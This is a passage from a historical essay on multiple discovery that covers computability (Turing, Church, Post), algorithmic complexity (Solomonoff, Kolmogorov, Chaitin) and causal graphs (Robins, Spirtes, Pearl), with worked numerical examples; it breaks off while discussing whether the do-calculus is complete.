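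In the 1920s Ackermann described a function that people can calculate but primitive recursion cannot define. This showed logicians that a natural definition could leave something out, since primitive recursion covered all the familiar functions of arithmetic and might reasonably have been taken for the whole of calculation. Ackermann's function builds on a series of operations: addition is repeated counting, multiplication is repeated addition, raising to a power is repeated multiplication, and so on. Primitive recursion can define each operation in the series, but not a single function that takes the position in the series as one of its inputs, because that function eventually grows faster than any function primitive recursion can define.

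The diagonal argument is a general way to find computable functions that a class omits. Suppose we can list all the functions in a class as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and can calculate each of them for every input. Then we can also calculate the function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. It differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so it is not in the class. The primitive recursive functions can be listed and calculated in this way, so they do not include every computable function.

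When Church proposed his thesis, Kleene tried to refute it in this way. He failed because some lambda expressions never produce an answer. If the list includes them, then d is itself on the list, say as the kth function. This gives fₖ(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which would be a contradiction if fₖ(k) had a value, so it has none. We can't restrict the list to functions that always give an answer, because there is no effective method for identifying them. Kleene became a supporter of the thesis overnight, and in 1946 Gödel called it "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal argument does not lead outside the class.

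This is arguably better evidence than the agreement, because it shows that the class survives an attack that defeats narrower ones. It does not rule out the invention of a new kind of calculation, a possibility Gandy acknowledged. Both kinds of evidence concern what a person can work out by fixed rules, not whether some physical device could calculate more. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against using the confluence argument to settle the question about devices.

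### Why Turing convinced Gödel

Around early 1934, Church proposed to Gödel that the calculable functions were the lambda-definable ones. Gödel called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested instead stating the generally accepted properties of calculation as axioms and seeing what followed from them. Church replied that he would prove that lambda-definability included any definition Gödel offered that seemed even partly satisfactory. Gödel soon lectured on general recursive functions, and Church and Kleene proved that these functions were all lambda-definable.

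Gödel was still not persuaded. He later wrote that he had not been at all convinced in 1934 that his own definition covered every possible kind of recursion. A proof that it matched Church's could not remove that doubt, since both definitions might be too narrow.

Church also argued from calculation within a system of logic. He showed that if each step in such a system is recursive, then so is every function the system can calculate. But he had no independent reason to think that every step a person can carry out by fixed rules must be recursive, which was the original question applied to single steps. The historian of logic Wilfried Sieg calls this the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. *Gödel's Reception of Turing's Model of Computability* (Kennedy 2017) quotes a passage in which Sieg extends the criticism to Gödel, Kleene, Hilbert and Paul Bernays, saying that none of them gave convincing,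 non-circular reasons for restricting the steps as they did.

Turing began with a human being doing a calculation on squared paper. He called this person "the computer", as was normal at the time, and asked what limits any such person must work within:

- **Symbols.** The computer can use only a finite number of different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look too much alike to tell apart.
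- **Attention.** The computer can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so comparing them takes several steps.
- **Movement.** The computer can shift attention only a limited distance in one step.
- **States of mind.** Only a finite number of them matter, because an infinite number would include some too similar to distinguish.
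- **Simple operations.** Any calculation can be divided into steps that change at most one symbol.

The next step depends only on the computer's state of mind and the symbols in view, so a machine can do the same work with an internal state for each state of mind. For readers who might find a state of mind too mysterious to match with a part of a machine, Turing added that the computer could stop after every step and leave a note explaining how to continue. The note would contain everything about the state of mind that mattered to the calculation.

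This argument addresses the possible shared error directly by explaining why the steps have to be simple. If Turing's limits are correct, a machine can carry out any calculation a person can, and Gandy thought Turing had outlined a proof of this. Whether the limits are correct remains a matter of judgment. Turing himself wrote that all such arguments were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Gandy thought Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. In 1972 Gödel objected that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its states might grow without limit. That may be true of mathematicians in general, but it seems less relevant to someone following fixed instructions, who is not supposed to use new insights.

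It seems that signs of robustness made Turing's thesis plausible to Gödel, but that he needed Turing's analysis to accept it. In a letter to Kreisel in the 1960s, Gödel wrote that from 1935 he had begun to find it plausible that his incompleteness results applied to all formal systems. His reason was that stronger axioms allow a logical system to prove more theorems, but not to calculate any new functions. He added that he was "completely convinced only by Turing's paper". Martin Davis, who had corresponded with Gödel, told Kleene that he thought the equivalence proofs had also helped. The record is a little less clear-cut than Soare's account, in which Gödel accepted the thesis immediately and had never believed the evidence from confluence.

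### What this leaves of the lone genius

Judged by the four questions, computability has an unusually strong claim to be a multiple discovery. Mathematicians proved that the definitions were equivalent, so their sameness doesn't depend on a historian's judgment. The definitions were equally general for functions of whole numbers, though Turing also covered real numbers. Turing and the Princeton group worked independently and finished within about three years of each other. Without Turing, the field would still have had the same class of functions and the same answer to Hilbert's problem, because Church had published both before Turing submitted his paper.

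The justifications were not equal, and the main question is whether Post's was the same as Turing's. Kleene described Post's 1936 paper as "containing the same idea" as Turing's. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Davis and Sieg, calls the two analyses substantially the same. Soare thinks Post did much less than Turing. The paper contains no proof of equivalence, no unsolvable problem and no argument that Post's worker can carry out every possible calculation.

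The models are almost identical, which is less surprising given that both men asked what a person does when working through a string of symbols one small step at a time. Post called the completeness of his model a "working hypothesis" and planned to test it by inventing wider and wider systems and reducing each to the first. He thought that if this succeeded, the hypothesis would become something like a natural law about the human mind. He criticized Church for presenting the same hypothesis as a definition, which hid the need to keep checking it. Post saw more clearly than Church did that the hypothesis still needed justification, but he had not provided it.

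Turing's analysis was therefore close to a singleton, though others were looking for something similar. Gödel had asked for an account based on the accepted properties of calculation, and Post wanted a psychological one. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann had already compared the decision problem to mechanical calculation in 1921, and Newman did the same in the lectures Turing attended. Hoare attributes Turing's success partly to a mind "uncluttered by the work of others", which fits the lone-genius account, but Turing got his problem, and perhaps the idea of a machine, from Newman, who knew the field well.

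It is hard to say how long the analysis would have taken without Turing. Post had been thinking about the subject for about fifteen years, and the Princeton group had had a correct definition for at least two, so the analysis was evidently not obvious even to able people who wanted it. Until someone found it, logicians could have kept proving theorems about recursive functions, but with less reason to believe that those theorems applied to every possible method of calculation.

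Turing's paper also introduced the universal machine, which can imitate any other machine by reading that machine's table from its tape. The theory of algorithmic complexity later required this concept. Post said that a system he had devised in the early 1920s corresponded to the universal machine, but he left that system out of his 1936 paper. The universal machine was thus arguably a multiple discovery, though in 1936 other researchers could learn of it only from Turing.

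## Algorithmic complexity in the 1960s

Algorithmic complexity applies Turing's universal machine to Shannon's question of how far a message can be compressed. Ray Solomonoff in Massachusetts, Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow and Gregory Chaitin in New York each arrived at it in the 1960s while working on a different problem. It is the clearest multiple discovery of the four cases, but hardly anyone noticed Solomonoff's version, which was the earliest, until Kolmogorov drew attention to it.

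### The length of the shortest program

The algorithmic complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x},

where U is a universal machine, p is a program for it and ℓ(p) is the program's length. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, compares two strings of 64 digits. The first is "01" repeated 32 times, so a short program can print it. The second begins 1100100001100001 and seems to follow no rule, so a program that prints it presumably has to contain the whole string. Shannon's entropy cannot separate the two, because it describes a source, and a fair coin is equally likely to produce either string.

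Most strings are like the second one. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can therefore have a program that saves more than 10 bits.

Students of Shannon's theory already knew the idea of measuring a message by its shortest encoding, but Shannon had considered only particular kinds of code. If any code is allowed, the measure seems to become meaningless. Solomonoff noticed this when he wondered how much data he could pack into a fixed number of bits. He could pack any data into one bit by choosing a language in which "1" stands for that data.

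### Why the choice of language hardly matters

The invariance theorem rescues the definition. It states that changing from one universal programming language to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. The proof relies on interpreters, programs in one language that run programs written in another:

1. Let p be the shortest program for the string x in language B. Its length is K_B(x).
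2. Write an interpreter for B in language A. This is always possible, because A is universal. Call the interpreter's length c.
3. Put the interpreter in front of p. The result is a program in A that prints x, and its length is K_B(x) + c.
4. The shortest program for x in A cannot be longer than this, so K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not depend on x. An interpreter for A written in B gives a similar limit in the other direction.

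Suppose that each of these interpreters is 500 bits long.

| String | Shortest program in B | Shortest program in A |
|---|---|---|
| A million digits with no pattern | 1,000,000 bits | 999,500 to 1,000,500 bits |
| A million digits, alternating 0 and 1 | 60 bits | At most 560 bits |
| 20 digits that B happens to have a short command for | 5 bits | At most 505 bits |

For the first string, the choice of language makes a difference of at most 0.05%. For the second, the program in A could be nine times as long as the one in B, but both are tiny compared with a million bits, so the string is simple in both languages. The theorem is useless for the 20-digit string, because a program in A that just contains the string might take 30 bits, far below the limit of 505. The string could be simple in B and patternless in A, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either language.

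The constant can also be much larger than 500. Someone could design a language in which "1" prints one particular million-digit string with no pattern, but an interpreter for that language would have to contain the string and so be about a million bits long. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, conclude that the number K(x) has no meaning for a single string, and that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer. This is strictly correct, but people who use only languages with short interpreters can ignore it for long, complex strings.

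### Solomonoff and prediction

Ray Solomonoff wanted to know how a machine could learn from examples. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, traces his interest in a general method of discovery to when he was about 16. At the University of Chicago he studied with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to derive probabilities from logic. In the 1950s Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, introduced him to Turing machines.

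Solomonoff came close to the idea in 1956, at the Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name. He described the problem of predicting how a sequence will continue, and McCarthy suggested finding a machine that produces the sequence so far and seeing what it prints next. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), the discussion stalled there. Many machines produce the same beginning and then continue differently, so a method of prediction also needs a way to choose among them.

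Solomonoff's answer was to prefer short programs. He proposed this in a report of February 1960, which he revised in November. If the shortest program for a sequence has n bits, he gave the sequence a probability of 2⁻ⁿ before seeing any evidence. Suppose the shortest program that prints the known digits followed by a 0 is 10 bits shorter than the shortest one that prints them followed by a 1. Then 0 is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely to come next. He also suggested counting every program that prints the sequence, giving longer programs less weight, since several explanations may fit the same data.

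Solomonoff needed the invariance theorem to show that these probabilities did not depend too much on the machine. Adding c bits to every program divides each program's probability by 2ᶜ, so switching machines can change a sequence's probability only by a limited factor. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi calls complexity itself a "side product" of this work. Solomonoff published a fuller account in two journal articles in 1964.

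### Kolmogorov and randomness

Kolmogorov had given probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, but they don't provide a way to tell whether a particular string of digits is random. In 1919 Richard von Mises had proposed a test for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The frequency of 1s must approach a limit, and that limit must stay the same when digits are selected by any rule that looks only at earlier digits. The sequence 101010... fails because a rule that picks every second digit, starting with the first, selects only 1s.

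Kolmogorov thought that infinite sequences could not explain why probability works in practice, where the number of trials is always finite. In a paper that the Indian journal *Sankhyā* received in April 1963, he called a finite sequence random if the frequency of 1s stays nearly the same among terms picked out by simple rules. He then needed to say what made a rule simple. He wrote that a full treatment would require a measure of an algorithm's complexity, and promised to discuss this in another article.

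Bienvenu and colleagues use the titles of Kolmogorov's talks in Moscow to estimate when he defined complexity. On April 24, 1963, he spoke on "A complexity measure for finite binary strings", so he may already have had the definition. He certainly had it by the autumn of 1964, when his colleague Leonid Bassalygo described it to a visiting Swedish student, Per Martin-Löf. Kolmogorov's 1965 article contained the first precise definition and a proof of the invariance theorem. He mentioned only in a single sentence at the end that the most complex strings could be considered random.

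When Kolmogorov learned of Solomonoff's articles, he acknowledged that Solomonoff had published first, but added, "I came to similar conclusions, before becoming aware of Solomonoff's work, in 1963–1964". Elsewhere he wrote that he had made the discovery "independently from and simultaneously with" Solomonoff. "Simultaneously" is a little generous to himself, since by his own dates he was about three years behind Solomonoff's first report, although their journal articles appeared only a year apart.

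Kolmogorov could in principle have heard of the result earlier, because Minsky had described Solomonoff's findings, including the invariance theorem, in a symposium report of April 1961. But both Bienvenu and colleagues and Gács and Vitányi accept Kolmogorov's account. The *Sankhyā* paper also supports it, because it shows him discovering that he needed a measure of complexity for a reason unrelated to Solomonoff's problem.

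### Chaitin and program size

Chaitin, who was born in 1947, developed his ideas over several years while the other two men were publishing their work, so his case is harder to judge.

Chaitin recalls that in a 1962 school essay he called a string random if no program shorter than the string could produce it. The idea had then been published only in Solomonoff's technical reports and Minsky's summary, which a schoolboy is unlikely to have seen. He says he then forgot about it until the summer of 1965, after his first year at City College, when a footnote by John von Neumann reminded him. Von Neumann had observed that some games are best played by tossing a coin, which seems to require a world that contains randomness. In the Mind Matters interview *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* (2021), Chaitin says he was reading Shannon, Turing and von Neumann in this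 period. He does not mention Solomonoff's or Kolmogorov's articles, though both were in print by that summer.

Chaitin's *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), the first paper to come out of that summer, measured a program by the number of states in a Turing machine's table and did not contain the invariant definition. Chaitin proved that the hardest strings of n digits need about n / ((M − 1) log₂ n) states if n is large and the machine can write M different symbols. The hardest million-digit strings need roughly 25,000 states with three symbols, and about half as many with five. Changing the machine therefore multiplies this measure by some factor, whereas it would add at most a constant to Kolmogorov's.

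Chaitin gave the general definition in the last section of a sequel, which he submitted in November 1965 but which appeared only in January 1969. The submission date would make him independent of Kolmogorov for practical purposes if the section was in the original manuscript, but he could have added it in the three years before publication. He knew of both rivals by the end of 1968. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kolmogorov complexity*, he cited them in a paper he submitted in October 1966 and revised in December 1968, probably one that appeared in July 1969. Chaitin therefore has a strong claim to have thought independently of randomness as incompressibility, but a somewhat weaker claim to the invariance theorem.

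He was mainly interested in what mathematicians cannot prove. Suppose a program searched through all the proofs in some logical system until it found one showing that a particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits, then printed that string. If the system's axioms are short, the whole program might take only a few thousand bits. It would then have printed a string that no program of under a million bits can print, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof. Nearly all long strings have no pattern, but one can almost never prove that a particular string has none.

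### Why hardly anyone noticed Solomonoff

Solomonoff did this work at the Zator Company, which developed ways of retrieving information and occupied a few rooms in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Gács and Vitányi list its staff as the founder Calvin Mooers, his wife, Solomonoff and a secretary, with occasional visitors such as Minsky. Most of its money came from the military. Mooers obtained a government contract for Solomonoff to do what he called "purely speculative thinking", with no requirement to produce anything for Zator's business.

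Although the firm was tiny, Solomonoff often talked with Minsky, McCarthy and others in Cambridge, and he drew on Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. His 1960 report went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. He also lectured at local universities, where, according to Grace Solomonoff, students fell asleep or slipped out by a side door.

Solomonoff's work nevertheless attracted little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it, which Gács and Vitányi date to 1968, eight years after the first report and four years after the journal articles. In *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) suggest two reasons why Kolmogorov succeeded where Solomonoff had not: he was famous, and he wrote clearly, with exact definitions and proofs.

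The second reason is a strong one. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff warned that "few rigorous results are presented". In the article he advised readers to modify one of his main equations if it was "meaningless, inconsistent" or gave unreasonable results. A mathematician can extract a proof of the invariance theorem from the article, but Solomonoff did not say clearly what he was proving, and his definition of complexity is easy to miss because he used it only as a step toward probabilities. Kolmogorov told his student Leonid Levin to read and cite the work, but Levin soon gave up in frustration, though he later admired it.

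Kolmogorov's fame also mattered, partly because it attracted students. Martin-Löf went to Moscow to work with him, heard about the new definition a few months later, and had proved two theorems about it by March 1965. In 1966 Martin-Löf published a definition of randomness for infinite sequences, and notes from his lectures in Germany led Claus-Peter Schnorr to take up the subject. Solomonoff had no students to develop his ideas, and most AI researchers of the time preferred logic to probability.

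Researchers usually call the concept "Kolmogorov complexity". Gács and Vitányi raise the possibility of calling it "Solomonoff complexity" but consider the usual name too well established to change. Hutter prefers Chaitin's term for the whole field, "algorithmic information theory", because it doesn't name anyone. The usual name looks like an example of Merton's Matthew effect, but Kolmogorov's reputation also helped Solomonoff, whose articles found readers because Kolmogorov had cited them.

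The delay to a discovery should therefore be estimated separately from the delay to its uptake, the process by which other researchers notice, understand and use it. Without Solomonoff, the first written version would have come three to five years later, but most mathematicians would have been able to use the idea at about the same time. Without Kolmogorov, the discovery would have come no later, but uptake might have been delayed by several years, until readers found Chaitin's 1969 paper or somebody made sense of Solomonoff's. So Kolmogorov, the second discoverer, probably made more difference to uptake than Solomonoff did.

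Slow uptake also makes multiples easier to see. If Solomonoff's report had drawn wide attention in 1960, Kolmogorov would probably have read about it before he needed a measure of complexity, and the case would be a forestalled multiple. Lists of multiples may therefore overrepresent discoveries that spread slowly.

### One definition, three purposes

The first of the four questions about a claimed multiple is unusually easy to answer here. By the invariance theorem, all definitions of complexity as the length of the shortest program for a universal machine agree to within a constant. This covers the definitions of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov and the one in Chaitin's 1969 paper, but not Chaitin's 1966 measure, which counted states. Kolmogorov and Levin later found that Solomonoff's probabilities, though they look like a different concept, contain nearly the same information as program length.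 For example, a long string with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ has a shortest program of roughly 5,000 bits.

The three definitions were equally general, but Solomonoff's was less well justified because his argument was so informal. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov worked about three years apart, on opposite sides of the Cold War, and had no known contact. Both drew on Turing's machine and Shannon's theory, which were in print by 1948.

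Under Patinkin's central-message test, these would still count as separate discoveries. Solomonoff's central message was about prediction, Kolmogorov's was about information and randomness, and Chaitin's was about the size of programs and later about the limits of proof. As with Keynes, the test is too strict for estimating a delay, because Kolmogorov could have used Solomonoff's definition to study randomness if he had known of it. Their different purposes also make it less likely that the three men were following one intellectual fashion.

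Purpose did affect how each of them used the definition. Solomonoff did not use it to define randomness, and Kolmogorov's 1965 article did not include Solomonoff's method of prediction. In 1970 Levin introduced a cleaner version of Solomonoff's probabilities as a natural tool for studying complexity and randomness. Kolmogorov had already told him about Solomonoff's work, but Gács and Vitányi say that Levin did not develop the idea in response to it. Without Solomonoff, mathematicians might therefore still have had the probabilities about ten years later, but perhaps nobody in Moscow would have thought of using them to make predictions.

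## Causal graphs from the 1980s to the 1990s

Several of the people who developed causal graphs learned from one another, whereas Solomonoff and Kolmogorov had no known contact. The same rule for predicting what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable was published three times. James Robins, a physician who had turned to statistics, published it in 1986. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a general version in a 1993 book. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published his version between 1993 and 1995. Pearl also devised the do-calculus, a set of rules for harder problems in which some causes are unmeasured, and no one else is known to have discovered it.

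### Seeing and setting

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the simplest kind, the arrows never form a loop. Pearl (1995) explains in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the main assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows one of any size.

Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients. Severity (Z) affects both whether patients take the drug (X) and whether they recover (Y), and the drug also affects recovery. The graph therefore has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

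| | Severe illness (Z = 1) | Mild illness (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Share who take the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 50% | 90% |

Of 1,000 patients, 400 with severe illness and 100 with mild illness take the drug. Of these, 200 of the severe cases and 90 of the mild ones recover, which is 290 out of 500, or 58%. If a hospital gave the drug to all 1,000 patients, 250 of the severe cases and 450 of the mild ones would recover, which is 70%.

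The first number comes from seeing that X is 1, and the second from setting X to 1. Pearl's later notation for setting is do(X = 1). The two calculations differ only in how they weight the severe and mild cases:

- Seeing: P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58
- Setting: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70

Here Σ means the sum over the values of z. Seeing that a patient took the drug is evidence that the patient was severely ill, but giving the drug to everyone doesn't make anyone's illness more severe.

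Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones recover without the drug. Then 72% of the patients who didn't take it recover, compared with 58% of those who did, so the drug looks harmful. Setting X shows that the drug helps, because 60% of patients would recover if nobody took it and 70% if everybody did.

The general rule starts from the fact that a causal graph splits the probability of any combination of values into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes. In this example,

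P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

To set X, we delete its factor, P(x | z), and fix X at the chosen value in the others. On the graph, we delete the arrow from Z to X, because severity no longer influences who takes the drug. We then sum the product of the remaining factors, P(z) P(y | x, z), over the values of Z to get the 70% above.

### One rule under three names

Robins came to the problem through workers' compensation cases, where lawyers asked him whether exposure to chemicals had probably caused a worker's illness. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that he took biostatistics classes to find out and was dismayed that the field excluded this question from formal discussion. In 1982 he began working on treatments and exposures that change over time.

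In such cases, a variable can be affected by one treatment and then influence the next. For example, a first course of HIV treatment affects a patient's count of CD4 immune cells, and doctors look at the count before deciding on a second course. Suppose 60% of patients have a high count after the first course. Doctors give a second course to 25% of the patients with a high count and 75% of those with a low count. Among patients treated twice, 90% of those with a high count survive and 60% of those with a low count do. A third of the patients treated twice have a high count, so the survival rate for everyone treated twice is 70%. If all patients received both courses, 60% would have a high count and 78% would survive.

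Robins called his rule the g-computation algorithm formula, or g-formula. For two treatments a₁ and a₂ with a measurement l between them, it is

Σ P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁),

added up over the values of l. It leaves out the factors for the two treatment decisions, just as the drug example leaves out P(x | z). Robins justified it with counterfactuals, the outcomes that each patient would have under different treatments. The formula is correct if treatment is effectively random among patients with the same history up to that point.

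In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called their version the Manipulation Theorem and illustrated it with a ban on smoking in a population where drinking affects both smoking and cancer. A completely effective ban removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, but a policy that only discourages smoking may leave it in place. The theorem therefore replaces the factor for smoking with a new one instead of deleting it. In the drug example, if a guideline led 60% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones to take the drug, these new values for P(x | z) would give an overall recovery rate of 67.5%.

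The theorem follows from the causal Markov condition and does not use counterfactuals. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it.

Pearl described each variable by an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. To set a variable, he replaced its equation with a fixed value. The resulting probability distribution is the original product of factors divided by that variable's factor. He later called this the truncated factorization.

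All three versions give 70% in the drug example, but they rest on different assumptions. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that Pearl's model is a strict special case of Robins's, because Pearl also assumes that all random disturbances are independent. In the HIV example, this assumption applies to the relation between a patient's survival with the first treatment and that patient's CD4 count without it. Nobody can observe both in one patient, so even a randomized trial could not detect a violation. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), Robins and Richardson call the model of Spirtes and his colleagues "agnostic". The choice of model matters for some questions about how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, but not for the basic rule.

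The versions also differ in what they were built to handle. Robins started with sequences of treatments, and his model can include variables that nobody could change. Spirtes and his colleagues allowed policies that shift a variable's probabilities without fixing its value. Pearl's 1995 paper concentrated on fixed values and treated such policies as an extension. In its basic form, the rule requires measuring whatever influenced the treatment and could distort the comparison.

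### The earlier pieces

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, drew causal arrows long before the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the statistics of the 1920s, especially a paper Wright published in 1921. He gave each arrow in his path diagrams a number for the strength of the effect. He could use these numbers to calculate how strongly the variables should be correlated, then work backward from measured correlations to the strengths. Critics accused him of extracting causes from correlations, and he replied that his conclusions also depended on the causal assumptions in the diagram.

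In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo showed how to use a system of equations to predict the effect of a policy. In his model, national income is the sum of consumption and private investment, and consumption depends on income. He asked how much people would consume if the government held income at a chosen level. To find out, he added adjustable government spending to the income equation and kept the other equations unchanged.

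Suppose people spend 80% of their income plus a random amount that averages zero. If the government holds income at 100, average consumption is 80. In years when income is observed to be 100 but not set there, average consumption usually differs from 80, because unusually high spending itself raises income. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) considers Haavelmo's procedure the basis of every formal approach to causal inference now in use.

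Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure in 1960. To simulate price fixing, they "wiped out" the equation that normally determined the price and replaced it with the fixed price. Harri Kiiveri, Terry Speed and John Carlin worked on the other half of the problem, the connection between graphs and probabilities. Spirtes and his colleagues write that by 1984, papers by these three and a few others had laid the foundations for a rigorous theory of causal inference.

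By the early 1980s, researchers could represent an intervention by removing an equation and could connect a graph to probabilities. But economists' models were mostly linear, and the graphs did not yet have a general rule for interventions. Spirtes's group and Pearl published the version of the rule that results from combining these two ideas. Robins reached the rule from a different tradition, which began in 1923 when the statistician Jerzy Neyman, independently of Wright, introduced a notation for the results of experiments.

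### Who learned from whom

Robins published first, in 1986, so he can't have learned the rule from the other two groups. The 1993 book is good evidence that Spirtes and his colleagues did not learn it from him. In their notes on sources, they wrote that people had used the Manipulation Theorem tacitly "innumerable times" but that nobody seemed to have formulated it explicitly before. They traced only a special case of it to an earlier paper, which they had written with three coauthors in 1991. They would hardly have described the theorem's history this way if they had recognized it in Robins's paper.

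Robins's paper was easy to miss because he had little formal training in statistics and used unfamiliar notation. Richardson and Rotnitzky admit that the paper can be difficult to read. After many rejections, his work on treatments that change over time did not appear in a major statistical journal until 1992. As with Solomonoff's report, other researchers were slow to take up the work, which left time for someone else to make the same discovery.

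Spirtes's group and Pearl were much less independent of each other. In their 1993 book, Spirtes's group credited Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) with showing them how to connect causal structure with conditional independence, where one variable provides no further information about another once we know a third. They called this connection essential to their methods for inferring graphs from data. They also thanked Pearl and two of his collaborators for letters and conversations.

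Pearl in turn credits Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines with the step from equations to graphs. In his 1995 paper, he attributed the idea of wiping out equations to Strotz and Wold, cited Spirtes's group and his own 1993 work for its graphical interpretation, and noted that his formula could also be obtained from Robins's and from the Manipulation Theorem. In *Causal Inference*, an interview about the history of the field, Pearl (2022) gave Spirtes's group more credit. He said that Strotz and Wold's idea "had to wait" until 1991, when Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines represented it by removing arrows, and that they derived the same formula as Robins. He dated his own first contribution to the subject to 1993.

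None of these accounts includes a claim that Pearl found the rule independently. His version is therefore evidence that the rule could be derived from structural equations, but it is little evidence of how long the field would have taken to find it without the other groups.

The statistician Stephen Fienberg may have been a fourth discoverer. Pearl reports that, according to Spirtes and his colleagues, Fienberg "independently conjectured" the formula in a 1991 seminar. Fienberg had joined them in a seminar on graphical models and coauthored their paper with the special case. He may have had the idea himself, but he was already working on the problem with people who were close to the answer.

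### What the do-calculus added

If nobody records severity in the drug example, we cannot apply the rule for setting a variable. We would know that half the patients took the drug and that 58% of those who took it recovered, but not how many of the others would have recovered with it. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug could be anywhere from 29% to 79%.

Sometimes other measurements can make up for the missing one. Pearl's back-door criterion, published in 1993, identifies which variables are enough for the adjustment in the drug example. These variables must not be effects of X and must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Pearl noted that the 1993 book by Spirtes's group contained an equivalent but more complicated criterion, so both groups reached this result too.

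The idea of a blocked path comes from d-separation, a test that Pearl developed in the 1980s:

- A path through a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) is open until we know B, which blocks it.
- A path through a common effect (A → B ← C) is blocked until we know B or one of its effects, which opens it. For example, an empty fuel tank and a flat battery may be unrelated, but if a car won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

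Two variables are separated if every path between them is blocked. The do-calculus uses this test to decide when we can change an expression about interventions into a simpler one. In their simplest forms, its three rules are:

1. **Ignore an observation.** P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)) if knowing X separates Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
2. **Replace setting with seeing.** P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows out of Z.
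3. **Ignore an intervention.** P(y | do(z)) = P(y) if Y and Z are separated after we delete the arrows into Z.

The full rules also allow for other variables that someone has already set or observed. If a series of these steps removes every "do", we can calculate the effect from observations alone.

Pearl's best-known example concerns smoking and lung cancer. Suppose an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene does not affect tar except through smoking. The back-door criterion fails because nobody has measured the gene, but measuring the tar solves the problem. To illustrate the calculation, let half the population smoke, and let 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers have tar deposits, with these cancer rates:

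| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 30% | 20% |
| Nonsmokers | 20% | 10% |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the effect of smoking on tar. By rule 2, setting and seeing are the same here, so tar would be present in 90% of people if everyone smoked and 10% if nobody did.
2. Find the effect of tar on cancer. The gene links the two through smoking, so we average over smokers and nonsmokers in their actual proportions. This gives 25% with tar and 15% without it. Rule 3 justifies these proportions, because giving someone tar deposits would not change whether they smoke.
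3. Combine the two effects. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15%, or 24%. If nobody smoked, it would be 16%.

In the observed population, the cancer rates are 29% for smokers and 11% for nonsmokers. Smoking raises the risk by 8 percentage points in this example, and the gene accounts for the other 10 points of the 18-point difference. This conclusion depends heavily on the arrows missing from the graph. If smoking also caused cancer in some way that didn't involve tar, the calculation would be wrong.

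The method was surprising partly because statisticians generally warned against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, and smoking affects tar. Spirtes's group also studied prediction with unmeasured causes, but put much of their effort into cases where the graph was unknown. Pearl's distinctive contribution was a small set of general rules for deriving effects from a known graph.

### Two proofs in one year

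In 1995, Pearl described it as an open question whether his rules could derive every effect that the graph and the observations determine, a property called completeness. If the rules were incomplete, a researcher who failed to derive an effect could not tell whether the calculation was impossible or just needed another rule.

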